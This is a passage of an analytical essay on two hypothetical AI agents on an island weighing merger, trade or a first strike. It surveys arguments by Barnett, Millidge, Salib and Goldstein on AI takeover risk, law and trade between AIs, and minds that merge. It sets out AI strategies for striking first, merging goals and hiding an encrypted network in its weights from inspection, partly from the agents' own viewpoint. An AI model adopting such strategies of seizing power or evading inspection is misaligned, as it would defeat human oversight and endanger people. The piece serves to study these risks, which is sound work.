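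Even a weight of 0.18 on Ash's goals may be worth less than it appears. Suppose the merged agent must choose, as before, between mathematics, the wetlands and a shared schedule worth 0.8 to Ash and 0.7 to Birch. It values the wetlands at 0.82 and the shared schedule at about 0.72, so it gives everything to the wetlands. In this example, any weight below about 0.27 gets Ash nothing. Ash should therefore ask for a firmer guarantee, such as a fixed amount of power that the merged agent must always spend on mathematics. In a related discussion, a participant suggested drawing the weights at random from an agreed distribution. A lottery that gave Ash's goals full control with a probability of 0.18 would be worth 0.18 to Ash, as long as Birch couldn't rig the draw.

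Ash also has to say what its goals are. Birch has a simple goal that it can write down exactly, but Ash thinks some of its own values may be mistaken, and a successor built around its current values would keep the mistakes. Ash could ask for a successor that continues its moral reflection, but that successor would remain open to persuasion from outsiders. Ash should negotiate before Birch can influence its values or not at all, because afterward Ash may no longer ask for what it used to want.

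### Law and trade

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI models, doubts that AIs will need to merge or conquer anyone. His argument is mainly about AIs and humans, but much of it also applies to relations among AIs. Personal wealth, national power and business revenue are all unequally distributed, but one party rarely holds more than 80 percent. He expects many competing AIs to bargain, trade and obey laws, as people do, because war uses up resources and the attacker may lose. A very strong AI would also gain little by destroying a weak one that posed no threat to it.

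Barnett accepts that AIs may become better than humans at coordinating, but he expects this ability to grow gradually. Power would then concentrate slowly enough for others to notice and respond. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent, and thought it might be significantly higher in the very long run.

Dai, one of Barnett's critics, asked why present AIs' inability to combine their goals should tell us much about future ones. Another commenter pointed out that humans are one species among many yet hold nearly all the power, and added that war damage on Earth might seem trivial to an AI that expected to use the whole solar system's resources. Historically, parties with military power have also often taken what they wanted from parties that had only property. Another critic argued that an AI with a temporary advantage might strike before losing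 it. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and he found the argument much stronger than the others for expecting a sudden takeover.

The lag-attack-defence model also depends on the temporary advantage. Birch is most likely to win just before Ash completes its defence, and a court that takes months to act would be too slow to change that.

Where law works in time, though, it can remove the incentive to strike. Suppose that trade with Ash is worth 10 units to Birch over the long run, so peace is worth 60 to it instead of 50. A strike is then worthwhile only if Birch's chance of winning is above 75 percent. Suppose also that other minds on neighbouring islands would take 20 units from any aggressor. Birch would then keep 60 units if it won, which is no better than peace, so a strike isn't worthwhile even if Birch is certain to win.

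Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a similar proposal for humans and AIs in a law review article. They argue that giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm would let humans and AIs make many small, mutually beneficial deals, and that over time the value of this trade would make peace the better strategy for both. The lag-attack-defence paper, which Goldstein co-wrote, leaves out repeated dealings, so the article explores one way the model's pessimistic result might not hold.

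Small repeated deals work well against ordinary cheating. If Birch sends bad forecasts one week, Ash can stop buying them, and Birch loses years of trade to gain one payment. These deals give less protection against a strike that disables Ash completely, because Ash can't refuse future trade and someone else has to punish Birch. Two minds alone on an island have no third party to do this, so Barnett's argument fits them badly. It is much stronger for a world of many minds with comparable power, if they can find out who carried out an attack and the attacker can't hack the courts.

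### Minds that merge easily

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described a future in which competing AIs cooperate so closely that the line between separate agents blurs. AIs could send each other their internal states directly instead of compressing them into words. They could also check each other's internal states for signs of deception, remember every past betrayal and combine their goals.

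Millidge thinks AIs could overcome the problem that has limited the size of empires. A pharaoh who sends out an army must trust a general who may want to take his place, but an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. He compares the result to the change from single cells to animals, and thinks joining a large mind might become more attractive than staying outside it. He also thinks everything might drift towards a single mind over time, since nothing would break it up once it existed.

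Millidge doesn't regard this as certain. Minds might gather for a shared purpose and then separate, as the cells of a slime mould do. A physically large mind would also think slowly, because signals can't travel faster than light. He says that a mind spread around a star might have one thought every few minutes, and that one sending probes to other stars would have to trust successors it could barely talk to. These limits don't help Ash, because light crosses an island 10 kilometres wide in about 33 microseconds.

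Replies to the talk disagreed about why minds would merge. Millidge suggested that a mind wouldn't join a larger one unless it could share the larger one's values. One commenter answered that an AI that wants staples and has 1 percent of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants paperclips. The merged AI would care 99 percent about paperclips and 1 percent about staples, and both original AIs might do better than if they had stayed separate. This is possible, but the weight of 0.18 in Ash's example shows that a small share of the goals doesn't guarantee a share of the results. Another commenter argued that minds that cooperate only because it benefits them will stop when it no longer does, which would make a loose union dangerous for its weaker members.

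Millidge's picture also depends on reliable mind-reading. A mind that can hide an encrypted network in its own weights could let a partner inspect all of it and still conceal something. Direct exchange of internal states also removes the barriers that keep a stranger's text from changing an agent's plans. If Ash can absorb Birch's thoughts instantly, it can absorb a hostile goal just as fast. Temporary merging looks especially risky, because Birch would leave with everything it had learned about Ash's weaknesses. Ash would be safer either merging permanently or staying separate and exchanging only the information each deal requires.

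### One target or two

A successful merger removes Birch as a threat to Ash, but outsiders may still attack. Suppose a third mind has a 10 percent chance of breaking into any mind it attacks. If Ash and Birch stay separate and have different weaknesses, a third mind that attacks both will defeat both 1 percent of the time. If they merge and pool their resources for defence, its chance of breaking in might fall to 5 percent, but a successful attack would then take everything they both had.

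The merger lowers Ash's own risk from 10 to 5 percent, but it is five times worse for someone who mainly wants at least one mind on the island to survive. The advantage of staying separate shrinks if Ash and Birch use the same kernel or come from the same AI model, because one attack might then defeat both. It also shrinks if they keep fighting, because minds that use most of their electricity to guard against each other may have little left to stop a stranger.

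Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a related argument about human safety. If each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing human values and only one AI survives, there is a 10 percent chance that the survivor shares them. If many survive, about a tenth would be on humanity's side and could form alliances, though a long war among the AIs might kill people anyway. In a merger of all the AIs, unlike a conquest, the friendly tenth could bargain for a share of the merged AI's final goals. But if their goals had little weight and no guaranteed resources, humanity could still end up with nothing.

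A merged agent can also develop new internal threats. It would probably run many copies to manage different parts of the island, and one of them might start using its resources to copy itself. Millidge calls this "mind cancer" and thinks large minds would need to keep their parts loyal, much as animals need defences against cancer. The merged agent would also lose an outside critic. If Ash and Birch learned in different ways, Birch might notice a mistake that every copy of Ash would repeat.

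The merged agent could reduce these dangers by dividing itself into compartments. It could run them on different software, give each only the permissions it needs, and let independently trained parts veto irreversible decisions. Each measure gives some part more power to resist the rest. With enough of them, the merged agent would be organised much like two separate minds under an enforceable agreement, and it would need the same protections against a part that tried to seize control.
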